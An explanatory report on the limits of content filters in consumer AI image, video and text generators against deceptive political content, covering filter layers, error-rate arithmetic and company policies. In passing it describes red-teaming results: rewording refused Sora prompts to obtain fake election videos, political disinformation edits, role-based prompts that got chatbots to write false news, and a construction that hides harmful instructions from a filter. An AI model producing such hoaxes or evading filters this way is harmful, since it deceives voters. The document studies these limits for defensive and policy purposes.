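# Limits of content filters against misleading political content in consumer AI tools

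## How image, video and text generators filter what people ask for

Image, video and text generators turn a written request into a picture, a clip or a passage of prose. Most people use them through consumer products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools by November 2026. No staff could review that many images, so providers rely on content filters, which are automatic checks that block, alter or refuse a request or its result. Besides the familiar targets of violence and sexual material, these filters cover deceptive political content, which is fabricated material about politics or elections that its maker wants an audience to take as real.

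The products change quickly. OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, in September 2025 together with an app for sharing the clips. In March 2026 the company announced that it would close the app, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) added that ChatGPT would not get video generation either. The app and website shut on April 26, 2026, and in OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* the company set September 24 as the end of access for outside developers. A later report, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, described a possible return; Google and xAI had meanwhile carried on with video. Sora is therefore a withdrawn product, but OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is still useful for how a company puts a video filter together. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks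 and safeguards.)

### Political fakes and their neighbours

A candidate fake shows a real politician doing or saying something that did not happen. An election-process fake is fabricated evidence about voting itself, such as a stuffed drop box or a forged memo from a county election office, and it need not show any real person. A candidate fake usually involves a name in the request and a known face in the picture, and filtering software can look for both, but an invented photograph of ballots in a dumpster involves neither.

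Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, describe testing the video app for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Sora blocked their requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in line with OpenAI's rule against depicting public figures. But it made videos for all three false claims they tried about fraud in Moldova's September 2025 election, including a scene of an election official destroying ballots. They tested only a handful of requests, reworded requests that Sora turned down, and ran no controlled comparison. Still, the results are consistent with a safeguard that focuses on who is depicted.

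Satire and openly labelled campaign material can look exactly like either sort of fake. A comedian's clip of a president falling asleep at his desk may match a hoaxer's clip of the same scene frame for frame. The two differ in what the audience learns about the clip and is likely to believe, and most of that happens after the file has left the generator. Platforms that host videos have more information. YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies*, for example, allow exceptions for videos that condemn, dispute or satirise the misinformation they contain. YouTube can check the rest of the video, its title and its description, none of which exist when a generator receives the request.

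A chatbot can mislead people by answering a question wrongly or by writing false material on request. If a voter asks whether officials in her county threw ballots away and the chatbot wrongly answers that they did, it misleads the voter. If a user who knows this did not happen asks for a local news story reporting it, the story can mislead later readers, even if the chatbot has accurate information about the county. Improving a model's knowledge reduces wrong answers, but it does not stop the model from writing false stories on request. That depends on which requests the model is set up to refuse.

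OpenAI tests whether its chatbots assert falsehoods separately from how they handle disallowed requests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety update on two chatbot models, covers the first under "Hallucinations" and the second under "Safe Completions". A chatbot's accuracy on questions about voting is thus poor evidence of whether it would write a hoax on request. The two problems can overlap when a user receives a false answer, believes it, and asks in good faith for a picture to go with it.

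### One request, from policy to account review

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for a realistic photograph of ballots in a dumpster. The request is first subject to the usage policy, the rules the user accepted on signing up. The policy cannot block the request by itself. Whether the request breaks the policy also depends partly on the user's purpose, which is not clear from the request because a hoaxer, a civics teacher and the designer of a thriller's cover could all type the same words.

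The prompt filter comes next and checks the request before the product generates anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that compares the request with company policy and refuses what it judges to be a violation. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all text and images before they reach the generator. If the user has uploaded a photograph to edit, the system analyses the photograph and instruction together, since each may be harmless alone but harmful together. These checks can use only the wording and any uploaded picture, so they can't take into account the finished image or where the user will post it.

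A prompt filter's categories determine what it catches. Google publishes the list for its image generation service, with a code for each category and a note of whether it applies to the prompt, the image or both. The list includes sexual content, violence, hate, children and "Celebrity", which covers photorealistic depictions of well-known people. A request for a fake image of a candidate could trigger the "Celebrity" category. The list has no category for elections or deception, so none plainly fits the ballots. However, it does have catch-all entries for "Other" safety issues and "Prohibited content", and the service may check for such content without listing a category for it.

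Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, the documentation for one of its image models, describes a "Politics" score that the software can return for a prompt, alongside scores for things like violence and illicit drugs. However, the list of filter codes has no entry for politics. Google explains that it does not filter on every attribute it scores, and that it does not disclose the scores of some internal filters. The published evidence suggests that the system can detect that a request concerns politics and take no action.

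Inside ChatGPT or Gemini, the request also passes through the chatbot, which its developers have trained to decline some requests on its own. The chatbot can use earlier messages in the conversation, such as one in which the user said he wanted to fool his neighbours. If he never mentioned his plans, it has no more information than the prompt filter had. A trained refusal also looks different from a filter block from outside. Google's software records a refusal as an ordinary reply but returns an error code for a block, so anyone counting refusals has to look for both.

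A provider may also change a request instead of refusing it. The clearest record of this practice, called prompt rewriting, concerns an older image model, OpenAI's DALL·E 3. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent the same 400 prompts about American politicians to it and two other image services every week from August to November 2024. OpenAI's software reworded every prompt it did not block, and users could not turn this off. A request for a photograph of Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for one of a "Caucasian male politician" on the campaign trail. Every original prompt named a political figure, but only 1% of the rewritten prompts did, and most of those used "Vance" as a first name.

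Removing a candidate's name from a prompt can prevent a fake image of that candidate while still giving the user a picture. It doesn't affect a request for ballots in a dumpster, which has no name to remove. A newer technique can change more than names. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the slower "thinking" mode of its image tool to transform disallowed requests into safe ones. This could in principle make the image of the ballots look less like evidence, provided the model flags the request as a problem.

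Then the model generates the image. Thinking mode can search the web while it works, so it might in theory find reports on whether the depicted event took place. But OpenAI describes search as a way to make better-researched pictures, not as a check on whether the event is real.

The output classifier examines the finished picture and blocks it or lets it through. Its advantage is that it checks what the generator made, however the request was worded. In the ballots example, it has only the request and a picture of paper in a metal container to go on. OpenAI says it trained the current version of its monitor to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as about policy, but the monitor can only detect intent that shows in the words or the picture.

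For Images 2.0, OpenAI published figures on how much each layer contributes across all kinds of harm. It generated 3,112 images from prompts written to break its rules, and an automated grader classified 685 of them as violations. The table shows the share of violating images that each layer would have stopped, along with the corresponding figures for thinking mode.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
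|---|---|---|
| Violating images among all those generated | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check would have caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image check would have caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| At least one of the two would have caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Neither would have caught | 27 images (3.9%) | 58 images (12.5%) |

The prompt and image checks overlap heavily. In standard mode, the prompt check caught only 60 violations that the image check had missed. Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images, but a larger share of them got past both checks, presumably because the model itself avoids making the more obvious ones. OpenAI's summary figure is about 99% safe for both modes. That percentage counts every image generated, including the many that were harmless to begin with, so it is a poor measure of how well the filters detect violations.

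Video needs more checks of the same type because a clip can mislead through its images or through the voice of an invented newsreader. For Sora, OpenAI ran its safety models over the prompt, the video frames, written descriptions of the scenes and transcripts of the audio. It conceded that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers". Text generators may rely mostly on the model's training to refuse requests. According to *Safety settings*, Google's guide for developers building on Gemini, the adjustable filters are off by default for recent models because Google considers the models safe enough without them. Only protections against core harms, such as danger to children, always stay on.

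An image that passes every check reaches the user with provenance data, which is attached to the file or hidden in it and identifies the tool that made the image. OpenAI uses both a metadata standard called C2PA and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These can help later viewers who think to check an image's origin, but they don't prevent the image from being made.

Account review comes last and can detect patterns that no single request shows, such as one account making forty pictures of discarded ballots in the week before a vote. It is unclear how far companies use it for political material. OpenAI mentions wider monitoring of its image tools after the fact, but the only procedure it details, which includes human review and account suspensions, is for biological weapons risk. For Sora, it described user reports, human review and penalties more generally. The review may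 come after the image or video has begun to circulate.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many of these checks use classifiers, which typically produce a score that the provider must convert into a yes or a no. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes how this works for text models. For each category of harm, the filter gives one score between 0 and 1 for how likely the content is to be harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. It sorts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. The developer then picks a threshold, the level at which blocking begins.

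In one of Google's examples, the filter blocks a response because it scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content, which counts as high. Its hate speech scores are 0.11 for probability (negligible) and 0.28 for severity (low), so the filter doesn't block it for hate speech. Under the strictest setting, the low severity rating would have been enough to block the same response.

Thresholds apply only to existing categories, and Google's current settings for Gemini developers omit "Civic integrity". An earlier version included it and defined it as election-related queries. Google's *Class HarmCategory (1.153.1)*, a technical reference page, marks the category as deprecated and the election filter as no longer supported. Going by that definition, the filter covered a whole topic, so a strict threshold would block a voter asking when the polls close as well as someone requesting an election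 hoax.

A voter whose legitimate request is refused has met a false block. The opposite error is missed content, which is material that breaks the rules but gets through. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces missed content but adds false blocks, and raising it does the reverse. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes settings that let developers of image tools make this choice. The strictest setting filters out the most images, while the loosest blocks fewer requests but may let more objectionable material through.

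Adding another layer of safeguards also blocks more legitimate requests. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports tests of GPT-4o's built-in image generator on thousands of conversations that began as outside testers' attempts to get round the safeguards. With only the prompt and output checks running, 4.5% of results were unsafe and the system blocked 5.9% of legitimate requests. Adding the chatbot's own refusals reduced unsafe results to 2.9% but raised the share of legitimate requests blocked to 14.4%.

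In real use, a filter blocks more legitimate requests for each hoax it stops than it does in a test, because most people are not trying to deceive anyone. In an invented but plausible example, 100 out of a million requests are for political hoaxes, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. It stops 95 hoaxes, misses 5 and blocks 9,999 legitimate requests, about 105 for each hoax stopped. Complaints from the people wrongly blocked give the provider a strong reason to make the filter less strict, even though it is accurate by most standards.

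*API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, is about what the poster considers excessive refusals. One error message in it lists the block as occurring at the output stage, under the category "sexual". In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reports having a signed agreement with the artist whose likeness the video filter rejected. Such posts are one-sided and cannot show how common false blocks are. The licensing case does show why permitted uses are hard to recognize, since the filter has only the face and not the contract that grants permission. A campaign asking for a picture of its own candidate would have the same problem.

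## Why deception is harder to recognise than violence

Filters lack the information needed to classify an image far more often with political fakes than with gore or nudity. A picture of a mutilated body is gory whoever asks for it and wherever they post it, so gore is largely a property of the picture itself. Whether a picture deceives people also depends on its context, including the caption, the claim the picture supports, the audience, and whether the event took place.

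Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), make this argument with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a fraudulent page or attachment. An email with an urgent deadline and a link is an ordinary office email. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the chatbot writing the email never receives. The chatbot could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They argue that the same goes for disinformation, because even a model that refused to write anything false could accurately summarise real news stories for someone who adds a misleading frame afterwards. They expect the missing context to make filters both miss harmful content and block harmless content.

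Fact-checkers regularly deal with misleading pictures that nobody has altered. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation in images and other media, uses the term "context manipulation" for attaching a false claim to an image, which is often unmodified. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), out-of-context images are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reported that they were also among the main forms of viral deception in the 2024 US election. A classifier that examined one of these unaltered photographs would find nothing false in it, because the false claim is in the caption.

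### A floor under the error rate

Suppose a generator makes the same realistic picture of ballots in a dumpster for 100 people. In this invented example, 70 want a still for a film, 20 want a slide for training election workers to deal with hoaxes, and 10 want to post it as evidence of fraud. A filter that examines only the picture has no basis for treating these users differently. Releasing the picture to everyone produces 10 errors, the fewest such a filter can average. Blocking everyone produces 90, and blocking half of them at random produces about 50 (5 missed hoaxes and 45 false blocks).

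The general rule follows directly. Let q(x) be the chance that someone who receives output x will use it to deceive, which is 0.1 for the ballots. A filter that releases x is wrong with probability q(x), and one that blocks x is wrong with probability 1 − q(x). The better choice is wrong with whichever probability is smaller. Averaging that over everything the generator produces, with common outputs counting for more, gives the lowest error rate that any filter can reach:

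lowest possible error rate = average of min(q(x), 1 − q(x))

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits the formula to Thomas Cover (1968). *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) notes that it can be written without reference to any particular classifier. A larger model or more training can therefore bring a filter's error rate closer to this minimum, but can't lower the minimum. If half of a generator's political pictures were like the ballots, with q at 0.1, and nobody could mislead anyone with the other half, the minimum would be 5%.

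For a rule against gore, q(x) is the chance that picture x breaks the rule. People can usually agree on whether a picture does, so q is close to 0 or 1 for most pictures and the floor is close to zero. This is the theoretical reason to expect a gap between the two kinds of filter.

The formula treats a missed hoax and a blocked film-maker as equally bad, but a provider may disagree. If it considers a missed hoax 20 times as harmful as a false block, releasing the ballot pictures causes 200 units of harm and blocking them causes 90, so it should block them. But 90 people with legitimate uses would then be refused. Changing the weights affects who is harmed, but it doesn't give the filter the missing information it needs to distinguish legitimate users from hoaxers.

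A low floor on the error rate doesn't necessarily mean that good filtering is possible either. If only one user in 1,000 were a hoaxer, the floor for this picture would be 0.1%, and a filter would reach it by releasing the picture to everyone, including the hoaxers.

Filters also have proven limits that do not depend on missing context. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that a filter can perfectly enforce a rule on a language model that can produce any finite string of text only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for certain idealised rules, such as one that forbids false statements of arithmetic, so every filter for those rules misjudges infinitely many texts. Unlike the Bayes error, this result sets no minimum on the average error, because infinitely many texts can still be a tiny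 share of what people ask for. For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, instead of demanding that a system never produce something.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on prompt filters from computing time. It constructs a language model that follows harmful instructions hidden in a cryptographic puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The paper acknowledges that the model may be contrived. A slower filter could solve the puzzle and read the instructions. But a picture of ballots may mislead only because of a caption that someone adds the next day, and no amount of computing time would let a filter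 find that caption in the picture.

### Why rarity makes it worse

Hoaxes are also rare, so a political filter wrongly blocks more legitimate requests for each hoax it catches. The table compares it with a violence filter, with each handling 10 million requests. All the rates are illustrative assumptions, under which political deception is both rarer than violence and harder to classify.

| | Political deception | Violence |
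|---|---|---|
| Requests that break the rule | 10,000 (1 in 1,000) | 100,000 (1 in 100) |
| Violating requests blocked | 9,000 (90%) | 95,000 (95%) |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 499,500 (5%) | 49,500 (0.5%) |
| Share of blocks that are right | 1.8% | 65.7% |
| Total errors | 500,500 | 54,500 |
| Errors if the filter blocked nothing | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The political filter catches nine hoaxes in ten, but more than 98% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. It makes 50 times as many errors as having no filter at all, whereas the violence filter cuts errors by almost half. To justify the political filter by giving more weight to missed hoaxes, the provider would have to treat each one as equal to at least 55 false blocks.

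Rarity and lower accuracy contribute about equally to the difference between the two filters. If the political filter were as accurate as the violence filter but hoaxes were still 1 in 1,000 requests, about 16% of its blocks would be correct. If it kept its own accuracy but hoaxes were as common as violent requests, about 15% would be.

Filters may not be less accurate on political content than on violence. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, the filters stopped 95.5% of unsafe material in a category called "violative political persuasion" and wrongly blocked 1.3% of benign material. For violence and gore, they stopped 95.1% and wrongly blocked 3.0%. In OpenAI's image tests in September 2026, slightly fewer political than violent images got through.

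With the Sora rates in the table, 6.7% of political blocks and 24% of violence blocks would be correct. The remaining gap would come entirely from the assumption that political violations are rarer. But persuasion is a different category from deception. An honest campaign advertisement is persuasive, and a fake photograph of a ballot box may contain no message. The Sora figures show that material is not necessarily hard to classify just because it is political. They don't measure how well the filters would do on pictures whose meaning depends on a caption.

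### Disputed labels, recent events and harmless parts

Real filters may also fall well short of the best possible error rate. One reason is that developers train a classifier on material that people or other software have labelled as acceptable or not, and those labels can be wrong even for nudity. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a first attempt at a classifier for "racy" pictures, in which the company labelled each picture according to whether its prompt looked unsafe. Unsafe prompts produced safe pictures often enough to spoil the training data. OpenAI then rescored the pictures with a Microsoft tool, checked 1,024 of them by hand to set a threshold, and made further changes to the training and to how the classifier examined each picture. On pictures from an early user trial, the classifier then caught 93.9% of racy images, up from 73.5%. On a separate test set, its false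 alarm rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

OpenAI could clean up those labels because a person can usually tell whether a picture shows nudity, but nobody can tell just by looking at a picture of ballots what it will be used for. Labellers who have to guess will bring their own views, and one may see a smear where another sees a fair political joke. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to the risks for companies and public authorities, warns that permitted and prohibited outputs are hard to separate because standards can differ with the cultural or scientific context.

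Disagreement among labellers is also an unreliable guide to how hard the task is. Ushio and colleagues discuss a well-known image set in which people labelled shrunken photographs. The labellers were so unsure that the estimated lowest possible error was higher than the error an existing model had already achieved. People who judge a political picture without its caption may likewise disagree because they lack information that a better-designed system would have, so their disagreement can't simply stand in for q.

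Filters have trouble judging claims about events that happened after their training. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a family of classifiers that other developers can use to filter prompts or classify outputs. NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4, lists elections, defamation and intellectual property as categories that may need up-to-date facts to judge fully. It recommends more complex systems for uses where those categories matter most. A classifier trained in the spring needs no newer information to recognise an image of a severed hand in October, but it does need it to judge whether a county closed a polling place that month.

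*Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation* (Schlicht, 2024) tested three chatbots on 50 false claims about politics and health just before the 2024 US election. When asked whether each claim was true, the chatbots said it was false or declined to answer in 149 of 150 cases. They were then given various roles and asked for news-style articles supporting the same claims, and all three produced disinformation to some degree. The one miss in the first test involved an old claim, well within the model's training period, so out-of-date knowledge was not the main problem, in this study at least.

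Some fakes consist entirely of harmless parts. Chowdhury (2025), in *Google’s Nano Banana Editor Makes Political Disinformation Effortless*, tried five edits based on familiar Indian disinformation, and Google's image editor made all of them without a warning. One changed the sari worn by Mamata Banerjee, then chief minister of West Bengal, into a hijab and Islamic dress, to suggest a religious allegiance. Another added a framed portrait of the Hindu nationalist thinker V. D. Savarkar behind India's national security adviser. A filter that looked for forbidden objects would have found none in either image, because clothes and a portrait are harmless in themselves. Recognising their political meaning requires knowledge of Indian politics. A more knowledgeable model might have spotted the implication, since the politicians in the photographs are well known. Five edits are too few to show how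 often the editor would refuse such requests.

### Violence depends on context too

The contrast between violence and deception is less sharp than this section has suggested so far. A picture of bodies in a bombed street could illustrate a war report, appear in a film or serve as a threat. Whether a sexual image is acceptable can depend even more on facts outside the picture. Narayanan and Kapoor first treated non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person shown has consented. Developers can refuse all such images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile trade for many developers, because users lose much less when a model refuses to produce nudes than when it refuses to write emails.

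Filters for sex and violence work partly because providers have chosen rules about appearance and accepted that some harmless content will be blocked. A filter can detect nudity without establishing whether the people shown consented. Llama Guard defines sexual content as responses that "contain erotica", which a classifier can check by reading the response. But its elections category covers factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, and checking for that requires knowledge of the facts. Violence falls in between, because the violent crimes category covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes, and a novel can describe a murder without doing any of these.

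This objection weakens the claim that deception is a uniquely difficult kind of harm, but it doesn't affect the formula, which applies to whatever rule the provider sets. A ban on nudity has a low floor because it replaces the hard question of whether someone consented with the easy question of whether they are nude. For deception, the question is whether an equally easy substitute exists and how many legitimate users it would inconvenience.

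### When the deception is in the request

The floor also depends on what information the filter has, which is often more than x alone. Extra information can lower the floor but never raise it. Suppose 4 of the 10 hoaxers in the ballots example tell the chatbot they want to fool people. A filter that can read the conversation can block those 4 and release the picture to everyone else, which cuts the errors from 10 to 6. The gain lasts only while hoaxers keep stating their intent.

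Other fakes work only if the false claim is in the image itself, where a classifier can read it. *AMMeBa* describes "self-contextualizing" images, which carry their false context as text laid over the picture. Examples include an invented news banner announcing that officials have dumped ballots and a memo on a county's letterhead giving the wrong polling date. Forgeries like these have probably become easier to make. In 2023 OpenAI's testers found that DALL·E 3 had limited ability to produce convincing official documents, whereas OpenAI promoted Images 2.0 in April 2026 partly on its ability to generate dense text. However, a filter has more to check in a long false memo than in a photograph without text.

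Results for text support this objection. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* documentation gives F1 scores for how well an earlier Llama Guard model classified chatbots' written replies to questions about images. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were right. The model scored 0.957 on elections, 0.947 on sexual content and 0.839 on violent crimes. A classifier can therefore find a false claim at least as easily as violence when the claim is written out.

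When it had only the user's request, the same classifier caught 62% of unsafe prompts, compared with 92% of unsafe replies. Meta attributes the difference to the ambiguity of requests that combine words and an image. Both figures come from Meta's own test set, and Meta says the tool isn't meant to classify images on their own. The results don't show that a similar classifier would recognise a wordless photograph of ballot fraud.

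### What a web search could settle

Since Images 2.0 already searches the web, a filter probably could too, instead of relying on what it learned in training. Fact-checking research suggests that outside evidence helps. *COSMOS* (2021), an early system for finding out-of-context photographs, was over 85% accurate at detecting whether two captions for the same image described different events. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) first worked out an image's true context, then used it to check the caption. It beat the best existing caption-checking systems on real-world examples.

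Both systems start with a caption, which an image generator often lacks. If a user asks for "a news photo of ballots dumped behind the Maple County election office", a search might show that no outlet has reported such a thing, or that the county doesn't exist. A request for ballots in a dumpster gives no place or date to look up. And a search that finds nothing proves little about a small county on election night, when reporters may not yet have covered real events.

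Search can show whether an event happened, but this matters less for images than for text. If officials in some county really did throw ballots away, a written story reporting it would be true, but a generated photograph of it would still be false evidence, because no camera recorded the scene. The same is true of any realistic generated picture that someone presents as a photograph of a real event. The filter therefore has to determine whether someone will present the picture that way, which it usually cannot look up.

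### Making the picture less useful as evidence

A provider can avoid the question by restricting realism, for example by drawing polling places, ballots and vote counts only as cartoons, as OpenAI's tools have done in response to some requests. The filter then has to recognise an election scene and a realistic style, which is much more like recognising nudity than recognising deception. This rule changes x in the formula. Few people will mistake a cartoon of ballots in a dumpster for evidence, so its q is close to zero even if a hoaxer asked for it.

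In the ballots example, the 20 trainers could probably manage with a cartoon, although a realistic picture would be better practice. The 10 hoaxers would get nothing they could pass off as a photograph. The 70 film-makers, the majority, would lose out. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many real users resemble them and how much worse a drawing or another tool would serve them. For most people the loss would be smaller than losing email, and perhaps comparable to losing nudes.

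A rule against realistic images also has gaps. Someone who wants to allege ballot theft could request a picture of a man carrying a cardboard box out of a school at night, then claim in the caption that the box contains ballots. To prevent this, a provider would have to ban realistic pictures of men with boxes. The rule is also hard to apply to written news stories, which have no equivalent of a cartoon style, although a visible label could partly serve the same purpose. The provider must apply the rule to the finished picture, because OpenAI's testers found in 2023 that changes of style could make DALL·E 3's misleading images more believable.

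Providers can also collect more of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes deciding access by who is asking and why, because the same output can be harmful or harmless depending on both. A film studio with a verified account could then get realistic ballots, while an anonymous user would get the cartoon. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer account review to safeguards inside the model, partly because a hoax that has already appeared online is evidence of the user's intent. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. That seems right for political images, because the invented news banner is readable before the image is released, but the meaning of the man with the box may become clear only after someone adds a caption.

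No one can yet give a single percentage for how much of the gap is unavoidable, because that would require knowing q for the pictures people actually request. The unavoidable part consists of ordinary-looking scenes that a later caption makes deceptive, true material in a misleading frame, and requests from hoaxers who don't reveal their plans. For forged memos, fake news banners and realistic scenes plainly about ballots or polling places, most of the gap is a design choice. A provider could restrict these by their appearance, as it does nudity, if it accepted turning away some film-makers and teachers. Its reasons for not doing so may be legal or commercial as well as technical.

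## What company rules and safety reports say is blocked

Most companies that make image and video generators have rules against deceptive political content. A usage policy restricts only the user, whereas a rule for the generator sets out what the product itself should refuse, alter or block. If a company has only a usage policy, a user can break it and still get the deceptive image.

### Rules for users and rules for generators

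Google has published both kinds of rule, and they differ on elections. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users from making misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" or impersonating someone without disclosing it, but only if they mean to deceive. It also forbids sexually explicit content and content that facilitates violence. Google may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

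Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list content the chatbot should not produce, including pornography, depictions of sexual assault, excessive gore and gratuitous violence against animals. They do not mention elections or politicians. The heading on harmful inaccuracies covers only falsehoods that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances, such as a bogus disaster alert. Gemini should presumably refuse to invent a news report of a shooting at a polling place, but an invented report that staff there threw ballots away does not clearly fall under any heading. Elsewhere, Google describes training Gemini on a "narrow set" of guidelines, giving self-harm instructions, pornography and very gory images as examples.

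In June 2026, Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Google's election page did not discuss safeguards against using Gemini or the company's image and video models to make deceptive content. By September, Richardson (2026), Google's vice president for trust and safety, had announced "additional protections to limit the creation of misleading election-related images" in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. She did not explain which images the protections cover or whether Gemini refuses to make them, alters them or does something else.

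OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid people to use its services for election interference or "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. They also cover violence, non-consensual intimate content and the use of someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. A separate ban on political campaigning applies only to campaign messages produced at scale, according to OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. A single fake photograph would not seem to fit that description, although the page lists "deceptive synthetic media" among its examples of prohibited uses.

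Unlike Google, OpenAI has also described political limits on the generator. Its system card for Images 2.5 lists political deepfakes among the risks of more realistic pictures and describes checks on prompts and images that help stop them. The company's safety tests include a "Political" category alongside sexual content and violence. But the card does not define that category, and it puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious figures. A good score on "Political" could therefore reflect success in blocking fake candidates, fake ballots or some other kind of request.

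The most specific rule came from OpenAI on October 20, two weeks before the 2026 midterms. In an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company announced that its tools would draw cartoons when people asked for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. OpenAI wanted to stop people mistaking an imagined scene for documentary evidence while still allowing illustration and social commentary. WPXI's *OpenAI launches election operations center to combat misinformation* (2026) relayed an example from Politico, a request for a picture of long voting lines. Long lines are common at real elections, so the rule also affects a newspaper illustrating a story about understaffed polling places. OpenAI has not published figures on how reliably the system recognises such scenes.

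Meta says much less about its own generator. In its election statement, Meta (2026) requires some political advertisers to disclose their use of AI and tells ordinary users to label realistic video and audio that they have made or altered digitally. It also removes false information about when, where and how to vote. These rules cover posts and ads. Bernard found nothing in the statement about safeguards for the company's Meta AI chatbot or its Llama models, though the Llama usage policy forbids users from creating disinformation.

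In August, 19 members of Congress complained in a letter to Meta that its election policies focus largely on paid advertising (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). They asked which rules apply to political deepfakes that users post and how quickly Meta removes them. They did not ask what Meta AI will generate. A press release about the letter, carried by Capitol Releases, criticised a new Meta tool for making deepfakes from users' likenesses without their consent. Meta withdrew the tool shortly after launch.

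xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, now publishes its usage policy under the name SpaceXSI. The policy forbids users to undress real people in pictures, depict them pornographically or impersonate them deceptively, and it bans promoting serious harm to human life. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI. A candidate fake might still count as deceptive impersonation, but a picture of ballots in a dumpster impersonates nobody.

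The image generator Midjourney has one of the broadest political rules. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes Midjourney as telling users not to make images for political campaigns or "to try to influence the outcome of an election". This would bar honest campaign posters as well as hoaxes. Midjourney has also long banned gore and adult content. The rule ConductAtlas quotes from Runway, a video generator, covers terrorism, mass violence and genocide. Both companies address these rules to users.

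| Rule | Election deception | Real politicians | Violence | Sexual content | Who or what it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies | Interference, discouraging voters | Anyone's likeness, if used without consent in a confusing way | Yes | Non-consensual content, anything sexualising minors | User |
| OpenAI Images 2.5 system card | "Political" category, undefined | Political deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Generator |
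| OpenAI cartoon rule | Scenes of interference or that may discourage voting | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Generator |
| Google prohibited use policy | Misleading claims about democratic processes | Deceptive impersonation | Yes | Yes | User |
| Google Gemini guidelines | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Gratuitous violence, gore | Explicit material | Generator |
| Meta election statement | False voting information | Scam advertisements, impostor accounts | Electoral violence | Not mentioned | People who post or advertise |
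| SpaceXSI usage policy | No clear rule | Deceptive impersonation | Serious harm to human life | Sexualised images of real people | User |

The documents therefore support the idea of a gap between the rules for users and the guidelines for chatbots. The gap is clearest at Google, where the rules for users cover election hoaxes but the chatbot's published guidelines do not. It is smaller at OpenAI, but before the cartoon rule, the company's closest description of a fake ballot scene was a phrase in its system cards about political imagery of real "places or events".

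### From blocking candidates to an opt-out

Companies were stricter about politicians' faces before the 2024 US election. BusinessLIVE's *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ad tools* (2023) reported that Meta was blocking its assistant from making photorealistic images of public figures. In December 2023, Google announced it would restrict election-related answers in Gemini, and it later extended election restrictions to image generation. OpenAI (2024) said in January that its image generator, DALL·E, had guardrails to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates.

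The following month, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and X, signed the voluntary Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to develop tools to reduce the risks, to look for deceptive election content on their services and to respond when they found it. The accord defined deceptive content as convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or false information about when, where and how to vote. This definition arguably did not cover a fake photograph of discarded ballots with no people in it.

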